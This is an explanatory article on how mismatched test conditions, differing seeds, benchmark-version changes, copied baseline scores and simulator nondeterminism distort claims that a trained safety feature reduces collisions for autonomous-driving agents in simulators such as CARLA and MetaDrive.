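# Confounded comparisons in driving simulation: how differing test conditions distort claims about a trained safety feature

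## What makes a simulated comparison of two driving agents confounded?

A driving simulator is a program that builds a virtual road, fills it with traffic and lets driving software control one of the cars. Researchers use simulators because they can stage dangerous situations cheaply and without hurting anyone. They often use them to compare two driving agents, which are programs that turn what the car observes into steering, throttle and braking. A researcher trains one agent with a feature meant to reduce harm and another, the baseline, without it. The researcher then runs both, counts collisions, and credits the feature if the agent that has it crashes less.

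A difference in outcomes can be attributed to the agents only if both faced the same test. The driving conditions are everything in a test run apart from the agent: road, weather, traffic, scripted events, random draws, and simulator settings. A condition that differs between the two agents' runs and also affects the outcome is a confounder, and a comparison that contains one is confounded. For example, if the baseline drove through heavier traffic, some of its extra crashes are due to the traffic.

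### How a test run works

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) describes the cycle for two widely used open-source simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. The simulator computes what the car's sensors would pick up, and the agent returns a driving command. The simulator applies the command, moves the whole world forward by a small step, typically 0.05 seconds, and computes the next sensor readings. The run stops when the car reaches its destination or runs out of time, and a scoring program then searches the record for violations. In CARLA, it checks for eleven kinds, including collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and static objects, running red lights, and driving much slower than the surrounding traffic.

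In closed-loop simulation, the agent's actions change what it observes next. If it brakes late, the car ahead is closer at the next step. In open-loop testing, the agent only proposes a path, which doesn't affect what it observes later. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, class the NAVSIM benchmark as open-loop because it scores a single four-second path while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. That leaves no time for small errors to accumulate. In a closed loop they do accumulate, so two agents that start in identical conditions soon observe different things. "The same conditions" therefore has to refer to what the test supplies, and even that is hard to define when traffic reacts to the agent.

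The test supplies a scenario and a seed. A scenario specifies a road, a route and a set of events. Bench2Drive, a popular CARLA benchmark, has 220 scenarios, each a route of about 150 metres with one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A scenario usually leaves some details open, such as where the background cars start or how a simulated driver accelerates, and the simulator fills them in with a random number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator and so fixes its sequence of draws.

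The seed controls more in some simulators than in others. In MetaDrive it determines both the road layout and the starting traffic, so Osikowicz and colleagues could make 1,500 scenarios by changing only the seed. On a Bench2Drive route, the road stays the same whatever the seed. Changing only the seed can therefore slightly alter a gap in traffic or replace the entire road layout, depending on the simulator.

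### The feature and the score

A trained safety feature is a change to an agent's training or design that is meant to reduce harm. The standard example is the collision penalty. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward as it drives and learns to earn more of it. A collision penalty subtracts from that reward when the car hits something. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one version for the simulator GPUDrive. At every step, the simulator reports whether the car has hit a vehicle or another object. If it has, the agent receives a larger penalty than the one for leaving the road, and receives it only once because GPUDrive removes crashed cars. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most common reward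 terms for CARLA agents.

To learn what a reward term contributes, a researcher needs a baseline that differs only in that term. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) includes an experiment that sets the collision penalty to zero and trains each model with three seeds. *CARE-Drive* (2026) has a tighter test of a different reward, which ties credit for progress to safety. All versions start from the same partly trained agent and get five more passes over the same data; only the weight on the new reward changes. The best weight raised a 100-point driving score by 0.101 points, and doubling that weight put the score slightly below the control's. Without that control, any gain from the five extra passes would have been counted as an effect of the new reward.

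The outcome also needs a definition. A collision rate can be collisions per run or collisions per kilometre, and the two can disagree, because an agent that gets stuck at the first junction has little opportunity to hit anything. Its exposure, meaning how much driving and how much hazard it meets, is low. CARLA's public leaderboard tries to balance safety against getting somewhere. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score of a route as

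driving score = percentage of route completed × 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

where n is the number of infractions of a given kind and c is the weight for that kind: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle, 0.60 for hitting a static object, 0.40 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50. If it hits one car instead, it scores 59.

Older versions multiplied the score by a penalty factor for each infraction, and Bench2Drive still does, with a factor of 0.60 per vehicle collision. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that, at a constant rate of infractions, this score can fall as the agent completes more of the route. An agent that hits two cars in each half scores 18 if it stops halfway and 13 if it finishes. Leaderboard entrants noticed this and began to end their runs early on purpose. In March 2025 CARLA switched to the formula above and advised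 against comparing results across the two versions. Under the new formula, the same agent scores 21 if it stops halfway and 26 if it finishes.

Collision counts and driving scores can also rank agents differently. Of eight methods Wang and colleagues compared, SafeDrive had the best safety sub-scores on NAVSIM but only the fifth-best driving score on Bench2Drive. They attribute the lower ranking to penalties for slow driving. That is plausible in general, since cautious driving can prevent crashes but use up the time limit. However, the Bench2Drive rules behind those scores measure slow driving in a separate metric and relax the time limit, so something else may be involved.

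### The observed gap and its two parts

The effect of interest is the difference in outcome when only the agent changes. In a situation fully specified by a scenario, a seed and the simulator's settings, Y1 is the outcome for the agent with the feature and Y0 is the outcome for the baseline. If the outcome is 1 for a collision and 0 for none, the feature's effect in that situation is Y1 − Y0, and a negative value means the feature prevented a collision. Statisticians call Y1 and Y0 potential outcomes. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and its wide adoption to Donald Rubin.

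Now let P1 be the distribution of conditions that the agent with the feature met, and P0 the distribution that the baseline met. Write E_P1[Y1] for the average of Y1 over P1. The researcher reports

observed gap = E_P1[Y1] − E_P0[Y0]

and two things change between the terms on the right, the agent and the conditions. To pull them apart, bring in a quantity that the researcher did not measure: E_P1[Y0], the baseline's average outcome had it driven in the other agent's conditions. Subtracting it and adding it back changes nothing:

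observed gap = (E_P1[Y1] − E_P1[Y0]) + (E_P1[Y0] − E_P0[Y0])

Both averages in the first bracket run over the same conditions, so they combine:

observed gap = E_P1[Y1 − Y0] + (E_P1[Y0] − E_P0[Y0])

The first term is the feature's effect, averaged over the conditions its agent met. The second compares the baseline with itself in two sets of conditions, so the feature does not appear in it. Social scientists use the same derivation, which *difference in means* sets out in these steps, and call the second term selection bias because people in their data often select their own treatment. In a simulator, the term comes from the set-up instead, and it can be hard to spot. For example, *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) documents a default controller in Bench2Drive that can replace a model's own steering.

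In an invented example, the baseline crashes in 4% of runs in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic. The feature has no effect in light traffic but cuts the heavy-traffic rate to 16%. Half of the baseline's runs are in heavy traffic, so its overall collision rate is 12%. The table shows the results as the traffic mix varies for the agent with the feature, with gaps and effects in percentage points.

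| Heavy-traffic share, agent with feature | Its collision rate | Observed gap | Feature's effect | Effect of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| 50% | 10% | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 75% | 13% | +1 | −3 | +4 |

The observed gap is five times the true effect with the easy mix, while the hard mix makes a helpful feature look harmful. Jakiela (2025) makes the general point in *Selection Bias* that this kind of bias can run in either direction. The true effect also changes, from −1 to −3, because this feature only helps in heavy traffic. Even a fair comparison therefore gives the effect for a particular mix of conditions, and the result is incomplete unless the researcher reports that mix.

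### Bias and chance imbalance

People often lump together two different faults here, and the remedies are different.

One is bias, which arises when the two arms draw their conditions from different distributions, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, so the second term of the decomposition is not zero. More runs do not remove this bias. If the feature is useless but its agent gets the easy mix, that agent will crash in about 8% of runs against the baseline's 12%. With 100 runs per agent, the 95% margin of error on that gap is about 8 points, and a careful researcher would claim nothing. With 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points, and the false gain looks conclusive. *Unconfoundedness*, from the same textbook, explains that a statistical model cannot remove bias by itself, and that what matters is how the units came to receive the treatment, which in a simulator test means how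 each agent came to receive its conditions.

The other fault is chance imbalance, which arises when both arms use the same traffic settings and list of scenarios but different seeds. The second term is zero on average, so there is no bias, but in any one experiment one agent may get luckier draws. If two identical agents each crash in 12% of runs and each gets 20 runs on its own seeds, the agent labelled "with feature" will finish with half the baseline's collisions or fewer in about 29% of experiments. With 2,000 runs each, this almost never happens.

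Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, illustrates the same problem on its safety page with an exam that 30% of a school district's students fail. Chance could explain why 10 students fail in a class of 20, even though the class looks much worse than the district.

A researcher can tell chance imbalance from bias by repeating the whole comparison with fresh seeds. A gap between the agents that came from chance will vary and often change sign, while one that came from the settings will persist. More runs reduce chance imbalance. Giving both agents the same seeds does too, and usually also makes the measured difference between them less noisy. Neither method removes bias, because if one agent's simulator has denser traffic, it will still have denser traffic when the seeds match. Different seeds are therefore a weak objection to a comparison with thousands of runs, but a difference in the settings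 is still a valid one.

### Running the same situation twice

A patient either takes a drug or does not, so the outcome with the drug (Y1) and the outcome without it (Y0) never both occur. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Collecting more patients does not supply the missing outcomes, because each new patient is also missing one.

Comparisons based on road driving are also confounded when the drivers face different conditions. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The company reweights its human benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot reweight by time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The company says that no perfect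 comparison exists.

For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) removed duplicate reports and then judged, crash by crash, whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Counting only those, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Any remaining mismatch would have to be very large to explain the overall figure, but a much smaller one could explain a 5% or 10% gain claimed for a safety feature.

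In a simulator, the experimenter can put the other agent into the same situation and observe the second outcome. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a simulator this way to build a test set in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* It shows what a car's camera would have recorded had the car braked or accelerated instead. Real driving logs don't contain this footage, so they reran the same CARLA world with the other action and recorded it. They used only short time spans in which the other road users follow predetermined movements.

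In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the other cars react, with the aim of training a better agent. When the agent fails at a task, typically by waiting for a gap until time runs out, they go back to a stored moment before the failure and let it try again in a more cautious or more aggressive style. Each retry begins from the same simulator state, including every vehicle's memory. At each step they draw one random number per vehicle and use it in all the retries, so that a difference in outcome reflects the driving style and not luck. A single matched pair can still be a fluke, because one style may win only under that particular set of draws. They therefore repeat the winning retry, alongside the original style, with fresh random numbers, and discard it if it fails.

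All of this assumes that the simulator really does repeat itself when asked to, and CARLA does not always do so.

### An early study in causal terms

Rana and Malhi (2021), in *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, explicitly applied this framework and called their agents treatment and control. They used highway-env, a simple simulator, for five tasks (changing lanes, overtaking in two-way traffic, roundabouts, intersections and U-turns). The treatment agents trained in crowded traffic among cars that accelerated and steered erratically. The control agents trained in the regular version, with everything else the same. Rana and Malhi then tested both agents in risky and in regular traffic, with 100 test samples and varied seeds, and subtracted the control's average reward from the treatment's. The treatment agents earned a higher average reward on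 every task, and the difference grew as traffic became denser.

Risky traffic during training is the treatment, so it should differ between the agents. Risky traffic during testing would have been a confounder if only one agent had faced it, but Rana and Malhi tested both agents with and without it. In the notation above, P1 equals P0 by design. They describe the set-up as equivalent to a randomised controlled trial, which seems fair with respect to bias in the test.

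Rana and Malhi averaged over seeds but do not report whether the two agents drove the same ones, so chance may explain part of the difference between the agents. How much it could explain depends on how widely the reward varies across 100 samples. Their printed formula also adds one of the control terms that it should subtract, though the surrounding text makes the intention clear. A bigger weakness is that average reward in these tasks falls when the car makes slow progress as well as when it crashes. A higher reward therefore does not establish fewer collisions, and their conclusion that the treated agents are better at preventing collisions goes further than what they measured.

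## Which differences in test conditions create apparent safety gains?

Suppose a safety feature has no effect, so an agent collides in 2% of runs in light traffic and 12% in dense traffic with or without it. Each agent gets 1,000 runs, but the baseline drives mostly in dense traffic and the agent with the feature mostly in light traffic.

| | Light traffic | Dense traffic | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
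| Baseline | 6 collisions in 300 runs (2%) | 84 in 700 (12%) | 90 in 1,000 (9.0%) |
| Agent with feature | 14 collisions in 700 runs (2%) | 36 in 300 (12%) | 50 in 1,000 (5.0%) |

The researcher reports that the feature cuts collisions by 44%. Splitting the observed gap of −4 points into its two parts gives

feature's effect = 0.7 × (2 − 2) + 0.3 × (12 − 12) = 0

effect of conditions = (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12) − (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 12) = 5 − 9 = −4

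so the whole gap comes from the conditions. The gap would also pass a significance test, since the 95% margin of error is only about 2.2 points.

With two traffic levels, the false gap equals the difference in the share of dense runs (−40 percentage points) times the extra collision rate in dense traffic (10 points). Even a mismatch too small to notice can matter. If 50% of the baseline's runs and 45% of the other agent's were dense, the useless feature would appear to prevent 7% of collisions.

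A difference in test conditions is harmless if it doesn't affect collisions, but it is hard to know in advance which differences do. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes that trained agents reacted better to car models and colours common in their training data.

### Traffic density and missing hazards

Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues (2024) list the mismatches they keep finding in published work. Their document, *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, is part of CARLA Garage, their public code repository. They deliberately name no papers, so their judgement that the errors are widespread is hard to check. Other work shows how much several of the errors can matter.

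Failing to adjust the traffic density can make a new agent look safer than it is. A researcher might leave the simulator's traffic at a light default and then compare the result with published scores from a benchmark that prescribes heavy traffic. The 2019 behaviour-cloning paper introduced the NoCrash benchmark, which runs the same start and end points at three traffic levels and counts a run as a failure if the agent has a substantial collision or runs out of time. The paper's best agent succeeded in 97% of runs in empty towns, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. The 41-point difference between dense and regular traffic was about four times the agent's 10-point lead over the runner-up in regular traffic.

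Newer agents are also sensitive to traffic. *AETHER* (2026) replaced the traffic in its test environment with a few cars that followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. About half of the episodes changed outcome, and the score went up. Because the replacement cars were fewer and also behaved differently, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from density.

Leaving out the scripted hazards also makes a test easier. The best-documented case is Roach, a reinforcement-learning agent that receives the true positions of other road users from the simulator and then teaches camera-based agents. Roach was introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021). According to *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of that paper wrongly claimed the best performance on the CARLA leaderboard,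 when its test had used the leaderboard's routes but none of its safety-critical hazards. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues later corrected this, and their abstract now limits the claim to the leaderboard's "public routes".

Roach did worse in later tests under the fuller set-up. *LangProp* (2024) reports a driving score of 63.4 for Roach on the leaderboard's public testing routes, compared with 72.9 to 95.2 for the five other expert drivers tested, all of them newer. Jaeger and colleagues attributed Roach's low scores to the lack of such hazards in its training. When they retrained it with hazards on a harder benchmark, it scored 22, or 34 with better training settings. Roach's original recipe still did badly when training included the hazards, so the problem went beyond a missing part of the test.

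Testing only the new agent without the hazards inflates its apparent safety gain. If neither agent faces them, the comparison is fair but covers easier driving, so a feature that helps only in emergencies will look useless. Choosing hazards because the baseline fails on them exaggerates the gain.

### Testing in familiar towns

CARLA has only a few virtual towns, and an agent can learn their particular junctions. Some benchmarks therefore withhold towns from training, and *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* lists training on those towns as a recurring error.

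*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) measures the advantage of training on the test towns, using an agent called TransFuser++ that drives from a camera and a laser scanner. One version trained without the two test towns, and a second trained on all towns. The second version's driving score was 90, compared with 70 for the first, and its collisions with vehicles were 0.18 per kilometre, compared with 0.63. A researcher who had added a safety feature to the second version could have credited the feature with a 71% reduction in vehicle collisions. The second version also had about a third more training data, but that probably explains little of the gain. In another of the paper's experiments, tripling the data raised the score by only 6 points and cut vehicle collisions from 0.79 to 0.73 per kilometre.

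Testing two agents on identical routes does not make the comparison fair if one of them trained on those routes. The driving conditions match, so they contribute nothing to the difference in crash rates. That difference is real, but it reflects one agent's familiarity with the roads as well as any effect of the safety feature. Familiarity inflates the apparent gain if the agent with the feature trained there, and hides a gain if the baseline did.

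Training on the test towns is acceptable on Longest6, a benchmark of 36 long routes, because the rules allow it. The comparison is fair as long as both agents had the same access to those towns, but it doesn't measure how well they drive on unfamiliar roads.

### Copied baseline numbers

Running a baseline takes time, so researchers often copy its score from another paper. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* gives the example of TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++. TransFuser has a weaker conference version and a stronger journal version, and researchers often cite the journal paper but report the conference score. This makes a new method's improvement over the baseline look larger than it is.

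Copying reported scores can also make a new method look worse by comparison. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* reports the results of submitting the published code of four leading methods to the CARLA leaderboard. Interfuser scored 34, against a reported 76, and TCP scored 48, against a reported 70. The best single version of TransFuser++ scored 62 on the same leaderboard, which is 14 points below Interfuser's reported score but 28 points above the score its published code received.

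*Common Mistakes* recommends re-running baselines instead of copying their published scores. This is a good way to get the test conditions right, but a re-run can also unfairly lower a baseline's score. LAV, another of the four methods, fell from 62 to 25 because its released software ran out of memory after route 53. The leaderboard gave no warning and scored zero for the routes on which the software crashed. The researchers found out only because some of the other figures looked odd and they wrote to the organisers. A re-run score far below the published one therefore needs an explanation before anyone uses it as a baseline.

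Copying a score from a different benchmark is even worse. The best agent on NoCrash had a 42% success rate there in dense traffic, but 92% on the original CARLA benchmark's task with traffic. The older task had few other road users and counted a run as a success if the car reached its goal, even if it had hit something on the way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, advises against calling any method state of the art without naming the test protocol.

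### Easier tests under an established name

Sometimes two different benchmarks share a name. According to *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, this is fairly rare but has happened several times with the CARLA leaderboard, whose name is prestigious. When both scores appear under one heading, the newer agent looks better because its test was easier.

Simple arithmetic can expose such a case. A planner called Think2Drive had a reported driving score of 56.8 on the leaderboard's "official" test routes. The official test server does not accept agents of its kind, which receive true positions from the simulator, so Jaeger and colleagues asked whether the score could have come from the leaderboard's public development or validation routes. Those contain roughly 90 hazards each, and Think2Drive's reported success rate was 84% per hazard. Each failure multiplies the score by about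 0.65. On average, then, one hazard multiplies the expected score by

0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944

and 90 of them, if failures are independent, multiply it by 0.944⁹⁰, or about 0.006. Even a car that finished every route would score about 0.6 out of 100, which is also what Jaeger and colleagues got by simulating 10,000 trials.

The CaRL paper concludes that Think2Drive's reported score of 56.8 probably did not come from the unmodified routes, and it is hard to see another explanation. Think2Drive, rebuilt from its published description, scored 7 on the paper's own benchmark, where the new agent, CaRL, scored 64. That result does not refute the 56.8, because the benchmark uses different routes and the rebuilt agent may be worse than the original. It does show that a score means little when other researchers cannot identify the test that produced it.

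### Changed versions and settings

Test conditions can also change between versions of a benchmark with similar names. When Jaeger and colleagues converted Longest6 to the newer version of the CARLA leaderboard, background traffic could reach 80 km/h, two to three times its previous speed. They named the new version "longest6 v2" to stop people comparing scores across the two versions. Comparing a baseline's old score with a new agent's v2 score would understate the gain, because the new agent faced faster cars.

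A change in the scoring rule can raise an agent's score even if its driving stays the same. An agent that finished a route but hit three cars scored 22 under CARLA's old multiplicative rule and scores 32 under the current one. Comparing a baseline scored under the old rule with a new agent scored under the current one can therefore make a feature appear to improve safety when it doesn't.

Bench2Drive has a similar problem because researchers report its driving score under two protocols, a stricter one that includes a penalty for slow driving and a looser one that does not. Wang and colleagues report that the same model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under the stricter protocol and 73.86 under the looser one. The published figures they collected suggest that no fixed correction would convert one score to the other. Of two widely used baselines, UniAD gains 8 points under the looser protocol and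 VAD gains only 3. As a result, VAD ranks above UniAD under the stricter protocol but below it under the looser one.

The looser protocol should especially favour cautious agents, and many safety features make an agent more cautious. The earliest CARLA leaderboard gave models a strong incentive to drive slowly because it had no penalty for low speed. *SimLingo* (2025) notes that most models drove very slowly on it, which made reacting to other traffic much easier.

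One shared setting also distorted the ranking of UniAD and VAD. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides a model's steering and points the car at the next target on the route instead of along the model's planned path. In some scenarios this happens in more than half of all frames. *Comfortably Stuck* re-ran both models on ten routes with the override switched off. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. In the same paper, a dummy driver that ignored its sensors, held a constant speed and steered at the route target scored 48.57.

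Across all 220 routes, with the override off and a second navigation fault corrected, VAD scored 46.18 and UniAD 37.58. In the published scores that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD led 45.81 to 42.35. The controller had done much of UniAD's driving but little of VAD's. Both models had used the same controller, so checking that their settings matched would not have revealed the problem.

### Can a mismatch be repaired afterwards?

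In the traffic example it can. The researcher divides the runs into strata, here light and dense traffic, works out each agent's collision rate within each stratum, and averages the rates with the same weights for both agents. With equal weights,

baseline = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%

agent with feature = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%

and the false gain disappears. It would disappear under any other weights too, provided that both agents get the same ones. If a feature does work, the size of the gain may depend on the weights, so the researcher should publish the rate in each stratum too.

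Reweighting widens the margin of error on the difference only slightly here, to about 2.4 points from the 2.2 it would be if each agent had driven 500 runs in each kind of traffic. The margin grows quickly as the number of runs in one kind of traffic falls. If the agent with the feature had only 20 dense runs, its dense-traffic rate would rest on two or three collisions and the margin would be about 7 points. With no dense runs, there would be nothing to reweight, and any figure for its behaviour in dense traffic would be a guess.

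A simpler fix is to compare agents only on the test conditions they share. *WZPlanner* (2026), which tests driving through roadworks, planned 228 routes for each of four methods and pooled results over the 211 that had valid scores for all four. If a route is missing because an agent drove badly on it, dropping it hides a failure. To guard against this, *WZPlanner* counts a run that ends in a collision as a result and repeats a run that ends because the simulator failed, using the same settings and seed. However, all 17 missing routes were in one town, so the pooled average gives that town less weight than planned.

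Both repairs need a record of the condition. A baseline score copied from a paper is usually a single average, and a researcher cannot split 9.0% into 2% and 12% without data from the individual runs. If the logs list the infractions and the distance covered, a researcher can rescore old runs under CARLA's new formula without driving them again. Rescoring cannot correct for the relaxed time limit in Bench2Drive, because the log of a run that timed out does not show what the car would have done with more time.

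Even with good records, unrecorded conditions may differ within a stratum. If "dense" meant 60 cars for one agent and 120 for the other, giving the dense stratum the same weight for both agents would not remove the bias. Weighting also cannot separate the effects of conditions that always change together, such as traffic density and behaviour in the *AETHER* experiment. Separating them requires new runs that change only one of the conditions.

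The choice of strata also matters. Researchers can safely stratify by traffic density and weather if they set them before the run, but the car's speed depends partly on the agent. In *Comfortably Stuck*, comparing models at matched speed made sense because the question was whether good driving scores require a rough ride or whether fast driving explains both. For a feature that prevents crashes by slowing the car, matching on speed would remove the benefit the researcher wants to measure.

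## How much do results change when the same agent is tested again?

An agent can drive the same scenario twice with identical settings and seeds and get different results. This run-to-run variation can make an unchanged agent look safer in one test than in another. Suppose an agent crashes in half of its runs on some scenario. If a researcher runs it twice without changing the agent and labels the second run "with feature", the nonexistent feature will appear to prevent a crash in a quarter of such experiments and to cause one in another quarter.

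### Repeating a single scenario

Osikowicz and colleagues had TransFuser++ drive each of Bench2Drive's 220 CARLA scenarios ten times, changing nothing between runs. They treated two runs as the same if the agent committed the same number of each kind of violation. By that standard, 96 scenarios (43.6%) gave inconsistent results, and 46 of those had three or more different outcomes. The true number of inconsistent scenarios is probably higher, because ten runs can miss a rare outcome. An outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten.

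A change in any count is enough to put a scenario in the 44%, so the figure doesn't mean that 44% of the scenarios flip between a crash and a clean run. The least stable count was for driving much slower than the surrounding traffic, followed by vehicle collisions. Within the 96 scenarios, the number of vehicle collisions per run had an average standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.03 for collisions with static objects and 0.01 for pedestrians. Some of the 0.32 may be miscounting, since the version of CARLA used (0.9.15) has a known fault in its collision detection.

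Those figures give a rough idea of how much the benchmark's total collision count can move. If the scenarios vary independently, their variances add up:

variance of the total ≥ 96 × 0.32² ≈ 9.8

so the total for one pass over the benchmark has a standard deviation of at least 3.1 collisions. (It is "at least" because the average of the squares can't be smaller than the square of the average.) The difference between two passes by the same agent has a standard deviation of at least 4.4. A safety feature tested with one pass per agent would therefore have to prevent about nine vehicle collisions before chance became an unlikely explanation.

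One of the least stable scenarios had six different outcomes in ten runs. The agent drives in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, and a car on its right cuts in. In one run, that car accelerates ahead of the agent before cutting in, and the crash is severe enough to stop the agent permanently. In another, the car cuts in while still behind the agent. They collide at a lower relative speed, and the agent recovers and finishes the route. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that a slight early deviation in the other car's path led to the different outcomes.

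An older version of CARLA had the same problem. For *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) cut the routes of the first CARLA leaderboard into 128 pieces and ran each piece ten times. Results were inconsistent on 31.3% of the pieces. In one piece, the agent meets a red car at a four-way stop. It sometimes crosses safely and sometimes hits the red car. In other runs the two cars block each other, and in one of those the agent eventually pushes forward and hits both the red car and a motorcyclist.

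MetaDrive was far more repeatable than CARLA. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent results over ten runs in the newer study, and none did in the older one. The MetaDrive tests used a much simpler agent and had no pedestrians or cyclists, so the difference may not come from the simulators alone. Still, the MetaDrive results show that large run-to-run variation isn't inevitable in driving simulation.

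Researchers sometimes discard scenarios that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of test cases were inconsistent, depending on the definition of a failure, and excludes them from its dataset. That may be reasonable for training a program to pick useful tests. It would be a mistake when comparing two agents, because a scenario that ends in a crash only some of the time is a close call, where a safety feature has the best chance of making a difference.

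An agent can also crash in every repeat of a test but receive different driving scores. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed, twice from an identical command. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then diverged into two outcomes with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. A researcher who recorded only whether the agent crashed would have seen no variation, but the driving scores could have been reported as a 21.5-point gain even though the agent had not changed.

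### Repeating a whole benchmark

Averaging over many routes smooths out much of this variation. LEAD's *FAQ*, which supports a public collection of driving agents descended from TransFuser, estimates that when the same agent is retested in CARLA, its driving score typically varies by about 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive, 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2, and 1 on a benchmark set in CARLA's Town13. These are rules of thumb, and the FAQ warns that the actual variation depends on the computer set-up.

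The number of routes explains part of the difference between the first two benchmarks. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of routes, so Longest6 scores, averaged over 36 routes, should vary about 2.5 times as much as Bench2Drive scores, averaged over 220. In the LEAD estimates, they vary about four times as much. Route length probably accounts for the rest, because an early mishap can affect more of the drive on a long route.

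In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022), Klingner, Müller and colleagues trained TransFuser on three amounts of data and tested each resulting agent three times on ten long routes in CARLA. They found that on routes that long, a single event, such as the car getting stuck, strongly affected the overall score.

| Driver | Driving score, mean of three tests | Standard deviation |
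|---|---|---|
| Trained on about 100,000 images | 16.8 | 4.6 |
| Trained on about 160,000 images | 28.8 | 2.6 |
| Trained on about 220,000 images | 32.2 | 4.8 |
| Hand-written expert | 46.8 | 7.2 |

The hand-written expert, which supplied the training examples, varied most when retested. It contains no trained network, so trained networks can't be the only source of the variation.

The gain from 100,000 to 220,000 images is 15.4 points, about four times its standard error, and so well beyond what retesting would produce. The gain from 160,000 to 220,000 is much less secure. It is 3.4 points, and its standard error is

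√((2.6² + 4.8²) / 3) ≈ 3.2

so retesting the same agent could easily have produced it. The agent with the most data also hit other vehicles at a 13% lower rate than the middle one, which sounds like a respectable safety gain but is again well within the noise. Klingner and colleagues concluded that papers should always report the standard deviation. Theirs covers only repeated tests of a finished agent, and training the agent again would add variation of its own.

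### Why do repeated runs diverge?

When two runs of the same scenario differ, they usually start to differ almost immediately. Osikowicz and colleagues recorded each scenario twice and looked for the first sensor reading or driving command that differed. The two recordings diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios, and in 217 of them they did so within the first three sensor readings, or roughly the first tenth of a second. The most likely source is therefore scenario initialisation, when the simulator loads the world and places the vehicles. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, again mostly at the start. The agent's commands differed first in only nine.

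According to *Synchrony and time-step*, a page of CARLA's documentation, the simulator's clock can differ between runs if the researcher turns on synchronous mode after loading the world. In this mode, the simulator waits for a signal from the researcher's program before computing each step. The clock difference slightly alters the physics and the timing of objects such as traffic lights, which can change the same agent's results when it is tested again.

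These early differences can be tiny. Osikowicz and colleagues scored the similarity of two recordings by multiplying together the similarities of all their readings and commands. In CARLA, the average score fell below 10% within 12 seconds. Those 12 seconds contain 240 steps and so 480 readings and commands, which means a similarity of 99.5% on each is enough to bring the score down to about 10%. Despite the divergence, 124 of the 220 scenarios had the same violations in all ten runs.

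Results can also change with the order in which the computer does its arithmetic. Computers store most decimal numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

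Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone does not make simulations unrepeatable, although people often blame it. On the same machine and software, the same operations in the same order always give the same rounding error. Results can vary when the order changes. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine, and game engines run tasks in parallel to keep the picture smooth. Which task finishes first can depend on what else the machine is doing.

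Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, which documents a toolkit for NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim, warns that changing the simulation's parameters during a run can start a similar chain of events on graphics processors. The processor may carry out operations in a different order, which changes the last digits of some results. After thousands of steps, the runs can be visibly different.

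A simulation can also depend on real time. By default, CARLA makes each simulated step as long as the computer took to compute it, so a brief slowdown produces a longer step and slightly different physics. According to BeamNG's *Deterministic Mode* documentation, one setting in that simulator likewise advances the physics by the real time since the last frame. The deterministic mode removes this dependence, but the documentation warns that other sources of variation remain.

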